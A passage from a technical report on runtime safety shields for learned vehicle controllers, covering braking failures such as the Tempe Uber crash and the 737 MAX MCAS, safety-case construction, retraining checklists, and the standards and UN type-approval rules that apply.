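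The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and several carmakers petitioned against the rule in June 2024, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, left the rule largely unchanged, and the Alliance's president predicted that it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

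The automatic emergency braking rule currently applies to most new vehicles from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests of 2025 models had found that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on needless braking and its dangers. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that a safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary.

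Complaints confirm that needless braking happens in traffic, but they are a poor measure of how often. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. If each car was driven for an hour a day, that is about one complaint per 320,000 hours. The true rate of needless braking is probably much higher, since few drivers write to a regulator, although some have sued.

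In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Tesla traced the problem to a communication fault between two chips, which could make the software misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles. The week before the update, the cars would presumably have passed a test for needless braking over a steel plate, so a manufacturer has to repeat such tests after each software change.

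### Tempe, 2018: braking held back

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in November 2019 that the automated driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

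Uber's system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The company had been concerned about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the system would brake hard only if hard braking could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the system sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

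When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at about 43 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the most Uber allowed the system, would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph if the brakes had responded without delay. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it in automated mode, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

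The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. The one-second delay made sense only if the operator was a dependable backup. In a test programme that counted needless braking, the delay would have looked like an improvement. Its danger would have appeared only in tests with a real hazard and an operator who did not respond. Uber afterwards removed the delay and kept Volvo's system on.

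### The Boeing 737 MAX: acting on one faulty sensor

MCAS, an automatic function on the 737 MAX, moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors and could act against the pilots, although it was not a shield for a learned controller.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. According to Indonesia's final accident report, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

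Boeing had tested needless activation in a simulator, but the tests reproduced the movement of the tail without the sensor fault that could cause it, according to an NTSB safety recommendation report of September 2019. In flight, that fault also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The Lion Air crew therefore had to deal with several confusing problems at once, while the test pilots had faced a single clear one. A fault-injection test should introduce the fault where it would arise, in this case at the sensor, and let all the consequences follow.

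In the revised design, which the US aviation authority approved in November 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. This prevents most needless activations, but it also makes MCAS unavailable when one sensor fails and the angle really is too steep. That trade-off is sensible for a function that an airliner very rarely needs. For the shuttle, which needs its shield every 100 hours, requiring two sensors to agree before braking would be dangerous, because either sensor could prevent the shield from acting.

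### Controllers that lean on the shield

The shield also needs to be tested together with the learned controller, because the controller determines the situations in which the shield must act, and a controller trained behind a shield may depend on it. Könighofer and colleagues count it as an advantage that the controller need not learn what the shield already enforces, since this can simplify the reward and speed up training. But a controller that has not learned to avoid obstacles will keep driving at them and depend on the shield to intervene.

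Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence in simulation. They trained controllers to fly a drone along a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250 for following the path exactly. Some controllers trained without a filter and others with one. Those with a filter started only from safe positions and lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction, multiplied by a penalty weight. The team trained each version five times, then flew it with and without the filter.

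| Training | Average score with the filter | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The controller with the best score behind the filter could hardly fly the path without it. A penalty ten times as large removed most of this dependence and lowered the score by less than 2%, although results without the filter still varied widely. The score measures only how well the drone follows the path. All the controllers broke the safety limits without the filter, including those with the highest penalty, though a higher penalty led to fewer violations.

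A controller's dependence on the shield also undermines the budget for hardware faults, which is based on only about one hidden fault in 20 meeting a demand before the next daily test. If the controller proposes something dangerous every few minutes, practically every hidden fault leads to harm, so harm occurs about 20 times as often as budgeted.

Other experiments also found that training can reduce the dependence. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties for interventions made a simulated running robot safer after training but lowered its reward. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains controllers to reproduce the filter's corrections. In an audit, 75 controllers were each flown or driven in simulation for 100 runs without their filters. In one class of controllers, the only variants that collided in the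 training scenes were the two that hadn't been trained to reproduce the corrections. That is encouraging, but 100 runs without a collision rule out only a collision rate above about 3%, and it is easiest for controllers to succeed in the training scenes.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that removing both the shield and its penalty tripled a measure of how far a simulated quadrotor strayed from its target, from 2.33 to 6.99. Because the experiment removed both at once, it does not establish how much of the increase came from removing the penalty.

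A controller trained without a shield can have the opposite problem. In the drone experiment, adding the filter reduced such a controller's score from 222.1 to 200.2, and its commands changed more than twice as abruptly as those of the controller trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1. The controller kept issuing commands that exceeded limits it had never met in training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) found a similar problem in robots trained on human demonstrations. A barrier function often pushed them into unfamiliar positions from which the controller had difficulty recovering. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path achieved a 51% higher success rate in simulation.

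Replaying recorded drives is a weak test of a new controller or a new shield. After the first override, the vehicle is in a situation the recording does not cover, and the controller's next proposal depends on that situation. The controller and shield have to run together in a simulation that responds to what they do.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation, because the controller learns to avoid unnecessary overrides by that filter. Oh and colleagues also assume the same filter in both when they prove that a shield need not reduce performance. A developer who changes only the shield's threshold therefore has to repeat the tests with the controller in the loop too.

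One test of one trained controller is not enough either, because training involves chance. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) reports on 880 controllers, with ten trained from different random seeds for each combination of methods. A manufacturer installs only one of its trained versions, so it has to test that version. It should run the version with the shield to count missed and needless activations, and without the shield, in simulation only, to measure how often the controller creates danger (the demand rate). If the demand rate exceeds the specified maximum, the developer should reject the version, even if the shielded vehicle passed every run.

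## Writing the safety case and keeping it valid when the controller is retrained

By the end of testing, the shuttle's developer has a hazard analysis, a specification of the safe state, a risk budget, a proof of the override rule and many test results. None of these alone shows that the shuttle is acceptably safe. The safety case connects them in an argument for that claim, so that an assessor who took no part in the work can follow the reasoning down to the evidence and look for gaps.

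### From the top claim to the evidence

The shuttle's top claim for the hazard of hitting an obstacle might read, "With controller version 12 and shield version 3, driving at up to 40 km/h on its mapped routes, the shuttle causes severe harm at most once in 10 million hours." The version numbers belong in the claim because the test results apply only to those versions. Six further claims support the top claim.

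| Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete enough. | Hazard analysis without the shield; incidents with similar vehicles | The model contains no traffic from behind. |
| The safe state is acceptable. | A specification for each entry condition; crash rates of stopped vehicles | The shuttle may stop just beyond a blind crest. |
| The override rule keeps the shuttle in the safe set. | The proof; a check that the installed code matches it | The vehicle runs a faster version of the code that nobody proved. |
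| The proof's assumptions hold, or a monitor detects in time that they do not. | Brake and timing measurements; a list that pairs each assumption with a monitor | No monitor measures the grip of the road. |
| The backup works from every state in which it may take over. | Fault injection; daily tests of the moving shuttle | Nobody tested a hand-over during a lane change. |
| The tests are sufficient. | Enough independent demands, in realistic proportions | The engineers who set the threshold had seen the test scenarios. |

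The proof in the third row holds only under its assumptions, so it depends on the fourth claim. If an assumption can fail unnoticed, the developer must estimate how often this happens during a demand and count those cases among the 9 misses in a million that the budget allows.

The tests also check the rest of the argument. If the first five claims were entirely true, the shield would miss nothing, so any miss in testing means one of them is at least partly false. The developer should find out which before running more tests.

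The last column of the table lists reasons why a claim might be false, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that makes defeaters part of the safety case, so an assessor can examine each one along with the developer's answer. If a safety case lists no defeaters, probably nobody looked for them.

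### An argument for the learned controller

The shield can stay within its budget only if the controller does not create too many demands, so the controller needs an argument of its own. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, present a method for this called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for components that learn from labelled examples, to reinforcement learning. It has six stages:

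1. Decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Translate them into terms that its engineers can work with.
3. Plan the training and the tests.
4. Train the component.
5. Verify it.
6. Test it in the complete system.

Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. If the component does not meet a requirement, the team goes back to an earlier stage. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they work.

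Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. It reached the goal in 60.2% of the developers' 1,000 trials and in 60.8% of the verification team's 500 random trials. When the verification team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, the success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage.

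An assessor could have objected earlier, because a result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of 57%. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the test results include only an average, so an assessor can't tell how many missions exceeded the limit. The paper also swaps two codes in its formal properties for a model checker. As printed, the properties require a collision in at least 60% of missions and arrival at the goal in at most 10%. The reported results suggest that the check used the right codes, but in a safety case, such a slip could mean that the proof concerns the wrong requirement.

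For a controller behind a shield, the first stage should include a maximum demand rate, such as one per 100 hours for the shuttle. Imrie and colleagues mention a shield only as a possible remedy if the vehicle crashes or enters an unsafe zone during the final stage. A developer who adds a shield that late still has to define the safe state, prove the override rule and test the backup in the vehicle.

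### Which documents contain requirements

A developer must meet a standard's requirements if it claims to conform to the standard, or if a customer or authority demands conformity. Guidance can support an argument, but a developer cannot conform to it in the same sense.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Content |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition in force; third edition close to publication | Requirements, with some guidance |
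| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition in force; third edition in preparation | Requirements, with some guidance |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Part 1 requirements, Part 2 guidance, Part 3 examples |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Requirements, with guidance |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | Requirements for the safety case |
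| AMLAS-RL | Research paper from 2025 | Guidance |

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces in full, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under the existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods are known for Class III. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III.

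It also grades how the technology is used. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing one. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At Level D, "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" prevent the AI from affecting the safety function.

A learned controller behind a shield fits the report's example of Level C, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, although a developer might expect it to be at Level D. The difference matters because the report offers no adequate set of methods for Class III technology at Level C, whereas existing standards are enough for all three classes at Level D. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may continue to learn during operation.

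The developer could try to argue for Level D by showing that the shield copes with any controller, however bad. If the shuttle's controller created a demand every minute, the shield would be allowed to miss only about one demand in 670 million, a rate no test could establish. It is more practical to limit the demand rate automatically, for example by taking a shuttle out of service after three overrides within 100 hours. The shield would then be allowed to miss 3 demands in a million. But even at the planned average of one demand per 100 hours, a shuttle would reach this limit by chance in about 8% of 100-hour periods. It is also uncertain whether an assessor would accept the limit as "behaviour control", since the report does not discuss this case.

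The report describes two forms of supervision that correspond to a shield: switching to a non-AI backup, and restricting the learned component to a safe range of actions. It warns that simple limits can restrict the component so much that it merely behaves like the limiter. Fixed limits on the output are also usually unsuitable for a moving machine, because it does not respond instantly. If the monitor itself uses AI, the developer has to justify how independent it is of the component it supervises.

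The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to set requirements for this subject. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI within a safety function and non-AI functions that keep an AI-based system safe. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

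The 2025 voting draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It offers no such route for Class III software, although developers can still apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. A shield that uses ordinary software for decisions and a neural network for detection would therefore have to satisfy both documents, if the network qualifies as Class II.

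The draft also sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate, audit and assess a system. A note suggests a safety case as one way to demonstrate conformity but does not require it. Voting on the final version closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. If Part 1 of the TS 22440 series comes out later, the standard will at first refer developers of Class II software to unpublished requirements.

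*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that, for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, and developers use it together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a provisional document that ISO must eventually replace or withdraw. ISO (2024) includes a clause that sets out requirements for conformity.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers begin the safety argument before they collect data or train a model, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). They derive the AI safety requirements partly from insufficiencies found in operation. If a shuttle's shield often intervenes near parked vans, the requirements for the next version of the controller should address this.

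UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, focuses on the safety case. It lists the topics the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but leaves the developer to set and justify the acceptable level of risk. It also requires indicators that show during operation whether the case's claims remain true. For a shielded vehicle, the demand rate is an obvious indicator.

### What a shield contributes to certification

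Hess and colleagues conclude that a shield directly helps developers meet the standards, because it demonstrably reduces risk and provides the recommended monitoring and intervention. They add that an explicit safe set makes the safety argument easier to follow, because the assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings are written down, which is rarely true of a learned controller. When traffic changes after training, the shield still blocks any resulting action that would take the vehicle out of the safe set, although it does not detect the change itself.

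The developer first has to define the operational design domain, identify the hazards and show that the list of hazards is complete, because a shield does none of this. The shield can guarantee only requirements that engineers can express in its model and whose conditions the sensors can measure.

It is not yet known how much testing a shield would save, and Hess and colleagues concede that certifying the safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller. In their view, shields have proved applicable in systems with few variables and well-structured surroundings. City traffic involves many variables, and its surroundings are not well structured.

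Despite this concession, a shield can still save money when the developer retrains the controller. Suppose, with invented figures, that validating each version of an unshielded controller costs 100 units, certifying the safe set once also costs 100, and checking each version behind the certified shield costs 20. Five versions then cost 500 units without a shield and 200 with one. The saving disappears if every retraining reopens the whole safety case.

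### When the approval survives retraining

The proof of the override rule does not depend on the controller, so many developers hope to retrain the controller as often as they like without changing the approved shield. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 reflects a similar idea. This is justified if the shield, the operational design domain, and the rate and kinds of demand all stay within the limits that the safety case assumes.

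Retraining the controller may unintentionally change the shield. If both get their list of pedestrians from the same neural network, retraining that network changes what the shield detects. The override software stays the same, but the earlier tests no longer show how often the shield fails to intervene when it should.

A rise in the demand rate breaks the risk budget, as in the earlier example of a tenfold increase. The demand rate is much easier to measure than the share of demands missed. If a new version creates no more than ten demands in 1,700 hours of representative driving, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one per 100 hours. Fifty shuttles can drive those hours in less than four days, whereas measuring the share of misses on the road would take 33 million hours. The shorter test is enough only if the new demands are of the same kind as the old ones.

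The new controller may also bring the shuttle into states where the backup does not lead to an acceptable stop. Suppose the old version waited behind parked vans and the new one overtakes them. If the shield intervenes while the shuttle is overtaking, the shuttle brakes to a stop in the oncoming lane. It hits nothing and stays in the modelled safe set, so the proof still holds. But the claim that it reaches an acceptable safe state is now false, and an engineer who looked only at the demand rate would not notice.

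Widening the operational design domain always reopens the safety case, even if the developer calls the change a "controller update". A developer who retrains the controller to drive in rain has to recalculate the safe set for weaker braking, test the sensors again and revise the hazard analysis. The same applies to a higher speed limit or a new city.

The surroundings can change even when the software does not. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose treating the certified baseline as a region and monitoring how far the system's current behaviour lies outside it. They acknowledge that no single number can measure this distance, so operators would have to track several proxies, such as test scores and sensor statistics. If the surroundings differ too much from those in the original tests, Eide and Holt would recertify the system or revise its operational design domain, but not restrict its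 authority. It would be safer to restrict the shuttle's operation as well until the new assessment is complete, because the old safety case no longer covers its driving conditions.

One suggestion for systems that change often is to agree on an envelope of permitted changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with its predetermined change control plans. For the shuttle, the envelope could fix the shield and the operational design domain, limit the demand rate, and list the states in which the backup may take over. If the approving authority accepts the plan, the developer could then release any version within the envelope after running the agreed checks.

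### A checklist for each retraining

The developer should work through these steps before every release, including small ones:

1. **Shield:** Confirm that its software, thresholds and sensors are unchanged, as well as every network whose output it uses. If any of them has changed, repeat the tests of the shield.
2. **Operational design domain:** Compare the roads, speeds, weather and permitted manoeuvres with those in the safety case. If any is new, reopen the hazard analysis.
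3. **Known failures:** Rerun every scenario in which an earlier version failed. Eide and Holt would make confirmed failures a mandatory part of recertification, and IEC (2026) lists new requirements for regression testing in the software part of IEC 61508.
4. **Demand rate:** Measure it in simulation without the shield, then in supervised driving with it. Reject the version if the rate exceeds the limit.
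5. **Kinds of demand:** Sort the demands by cause, such as pedestrians, junctions or rain, and compare the proportions with those in the original tests. If a difficult kind has become more common, recalculate the share the shield is likely to miss.
6. **Hand-over states:** Record the speed, position and steering angle at each override. Test the backup from any combination that earlier tests did not cover.
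7. **Complete system:** Run the new controller and the shield together, and count missed and needless activations.
8. **Safety case:** Enter the new version number, review the defeaters and have an independent assessor confirm that the change lies within the agreed envelope.
9. **Release:** Start with a small part of the fleet and keep the old version ready. Decide beforehand how many overrides will trigger a return to it.

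A change that fails step 1 or 2 is outside the envelope, however good the later results are. A successful check covers only the released version. A controller that keeps learning on the road would need the same checks after every change to its behaviour. This is impractical, so developers should collect data during operation and retrain between releases.

### Questions for the developer

An assessor learns most from questions that require a specific figure, date or example. The answers below should lead to a closer examination.

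| Question | Worrying answer | Why it should worry the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the current controller create a demand? | "The shield makes that irrelevant." | The shield's permitted share of misses depends on the demand rate. |
| Which assumption of the proof do you trust least? | "We have validated them all." | The developer has probably not looked for defeaters. |
| Is the code in the vehicle the code that you proved? | "It is the same algorithm, but faster." | A shortcut in the code can invalidate the proof. |
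| What do the controller and the shield share? | "Only the perception system." | An overlooked pedestrian is missing from both. |
| When did the backup last stop a moving vehicle with the main power off? | "When we commissioned the vehicle." | A fault may have been hidden since then. |
| How often did you run the final test? | "Until it passed." | The result no longer supports the stated confidence. |
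| Overrides fell by half after the last update. Why? | "The new controller is safer." | The shield may instead be missing more demands. |
| What result would make you withdraw the new version? | "A serious accident." | Nobody has set a limit that would prevent one. |
| Who can stop a release? | "The project manager decides." | The person responsible for the deadline also judges the safety case. |

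## Getting a road vehicle approved

A manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a car with a learned controller in Europe or Japan, while in the United States it certifies its own cars. Which approval rule applies depends mostly on who has to drive when the system reaches its limits. Most of the rules come from a UN forum for vehicle regulations, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals.

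| Rule | What it covers | Who or what takes over | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Driver assistance | The driver, at any moment | In force since September 2024 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping | The driver, after a warning; otherwise the system stops the car | In force since January 2021 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in three uses | The system itself | In force, amended in March 2026 |
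| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving systems in general | A fallback user or the system | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 | The same as No. 185 | A fallback user or the system | Adopted in June 2026; needs national legislation |

### Driver assistance

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The driver remains responsible even when the system starts a lane change on its own. The system must always allow "driver override", the regulation's term for the driver intervening with the pedals, gears or steering wheel. A shield in such a car can block the learned controller's commands but must not prevent the driver from intervening.

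The wording of each requirement in the regulation determines how the authority assesses it. If "the system shall" do something, it has to succeed in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which success is impossible or inappropriate. "Shall be designed to" means that the authority examines the design, such as the control strategy, because tests alone would reveal too little. A proof of the override rule is therefore most useful for "shall be designed to" requirements, while "shall" requirements call for test results.

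The car must monitor whether the driver is holding the wheel, looking at the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must stop completely, so even a Level 2 car needs a backup policy. UNECE acknowledges that current monitors cannot directly detect a driver who looks at the road while thinking of something else. It also warns that drivers supervise a system less as it improves. Both points weaken any safety argument that relies on the driver to catch what the shield misses.

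### Automated lane keeping

Regulation No. 157 lets the driver stop supervising. According to the text reposted by MarkLines, an automotive data service, the system must manage all situations, including failures, and the driver can override it at any time. The first version limited speed to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, manufacturers have been able to obtain approval for speeds up to 130 km/h.

The regulation defines three responses to trouble:

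- In a *transition demand*, the system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime.
- If the driver does not respond, the system begins a *minimal risk manoeuvre* and brings the car to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand, unless there is a severe failure.
- If a collision is imminent, the system performs an *emergency manoeuvre* straight away, braking as hard as necessary or swerving.

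A car still travelling at 30 m/s ten seconds after the demand needs another 7.5 seconds and 113 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². Its steering, brakes, sensors and power supply must therefore keep working for at least 17.5 seconds after the demand.

Of the three, the emergency manoeuvre is the closest to an override by a shield. A collision counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. In the braking example, the car needs v²/(2d) = 2.25 m/s² to stop when it is 8 m from the obstacle and 5 m/s² at 3.6 m, so the switching rule acts at the legal limit. The barrier function starts braking at 6.6 m and peaks at about 4 m/s², so its braking never counts as an emergency manoeuvre. Counting emergency manoeuvres would therefore be a misleading way for an authority to compare the two designs.

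One requirement in No. 157 closely resembles the formula for a shield. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. Multiplying by v turns this into a distance, v²/(2a) + vτ, with a = 6 m/s² and τ = 0.35 s. This is the corrected switching distance for a shield with delayed brakes, without the allowance for sensor error. A car that brakes at only 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s satisfies the rule for speed differences of up to 9 m/s, but not for larger ones. For situations that the specific rules do not cover, the text published by the legal database Lexploria requires the system to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

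The regulation also sets minimum following distances, such as 26.7 m at 60 km/h, which assume that the vehicle in front is moving. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 60 km/h needs 27.8 m to stop, even if it starts braking without delay. A shield built only from the table of following distances would therefore comply with the table but could still let the car hit a stationary one.

Each car must have a recorder that logs events such as activation, transition demands, emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres and severe failures. The log has no separate entry for a shield replacing the learned controller's command, so a developer who wants to count overrides has to record them separately.

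### Fully automated vehicles in the EU

The EU regulation of 2022 covers vehicles that drive in a predefined area or between fixed points on a predefined route, as well as automated valet parking. It requires both "functional safety", which corresponds to the subject of ISO 26262, and "operational safety", which corresponds to that of ISO 21448.

Driverless vehicles have so far reached the EU market through a small-series scheme, which limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes unlimited numbers possible, but only for valet parking. It limits the speed to 30 km/h and requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. This requirement replaces the general provisions on which collisions a fully automated vehicle must avoid.

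Such a rule is realistic only because cars park at low speed. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s needs 8.6 m to stop from 30 km/h. If a person could step out 3 m ahead, the same car must drive no faster than about 16 km/h to stop in time. This limit matters because the tests include obstructed moving objects.

Testers also place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies it. This is somewhat circular, because a system that cannot detect small children could be tested with a larger dummy. Since the duty to avoid all collisions still applies and the approval authority sets the pass criteria, the authority should insist on a dummy the size of the smallest child likely to be in a car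 park.

### When No. 185 takes effect

The UN forum adopted No. 185 and GTR 26 on 24 June 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July, countries in the 1958 agreement have six months to object to No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, it enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that both instruments would enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for No. 185.

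GTR 26 comes under a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States is a party. It has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law, and must explain why in writing if it finds that it cannot.

Both texts rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring in service, and less on tests with fixed pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. The European Commission justified a similar approach in 2022 by writing that automated driving systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone. Even 100 track tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that a shield misses fewer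 than about 3 demands in 100, far above the shuttle's limit of 9 in a million.

### What No. 185 requires of shields and backups

Under the new rules, an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document of 13 November 2026 that explains how to apply both texts. In earlier guidance wording on GlobalAutoRegs, the human driver is a general concept, and manufacturers are expected to explain how they apply it, with no single method presumed better. A developer could therefore compare the shuttle with accident statistics, a model of a careful driver, or both. The guidance helps with interpretation but, according to GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) summary of a May draft, introduces no new obligations.

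**Handing over to a person.** If a feature relies on a person to take over driving (a "fallback user"), the vehicle must continuously check that this person is awake and correctly seated before it hands over. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed stricter rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The automated driving system would reduce its control gradually as the person takes over and could increase it again if the vehicle became unsafe, in effect acting as a shield for the human driver. If the person were not suitably engaged when the time allowed for the handover ran out, the system would have to stop the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition.

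A feature without a fallback user has to reach that condition by itself. The drafters have not fully worked out how fallback should differ between features with and without a fallback user. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts recommended in April 2026 leaving an explanation out of the guidance until the next phase of work, to avoid speculating.

The documentation must describe how each feature responds to failures. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the final edits to the GTR list fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and the removal of automated driving functions as possible responses. A shield with its own radar provides diversity, and its backup policy provides fallback operation. The developer can describe both in this part of the documentation without having to fit them into a prescribed design.

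The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the automated driving system, including parts from suppliers. It also has to write a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and have it independently reviewed. For each simulation tool, it must document what the tool covers and its limits, such as simulated radar that performs unrealistically well in heavy rain.

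**Confirmatory tests.** An authority may run its own tests on a track or on public roads to check the manufacturer's claims. Under the GTR, each country decides whether to do so. The authority can choose these tests well only if the safety case identifies its weakest assumptions. A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in No. 185 with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa.

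**Data recorder.** Vehicles must store safety-relevant data, including images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a recorded event. In the braking example, the approach and stop take less than 2 seconds, so the images would cover both. But they would not show whether the learned controller or the shield applied the brakes. To establish this, the developer should also store the proposed action, the action applied, the measured margin and the software versions.

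Manufacturers must report serious events and send periodic reports on the fleet. The thresholds in the draft GTR include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires the vehicle to be towed. SAE notes that failing to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary is also reportable. A successful override does not by itself meet the injury or damage thresholds.

The European Commission has begun to study indicators that could warn of crashes. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, it tested simple ones on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832. Overrides should be tested as a warning indicator in the same way.

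The forum expects to amend both texts at least twice in the next phase. The working group's first meeting of that phase begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026. One item on the agenda for the phase is what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's taxis during the San Francisco power cut.

### Whether the rules mention shields or learning

None of these rules requires a shield or sets a reliability target for one. Neither the EU regulation nor No. 171 defines "shield" or "learned controller". The nearest EU term is "control strategy", which covers speed restrictions, collision avoidance and minimal risk manoeuvres. It applies whether the strategy is a set of hand-written rules or a neural network.

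This neutrality lets a developer choose any design, but the developer gets no automatic credit for using a shield. An authority has no checklist for the demand rate, the proof of the override rule or the independence of the shield's sensors, so the developer has to include these in the safety case and the assessor has to know to ask for them.

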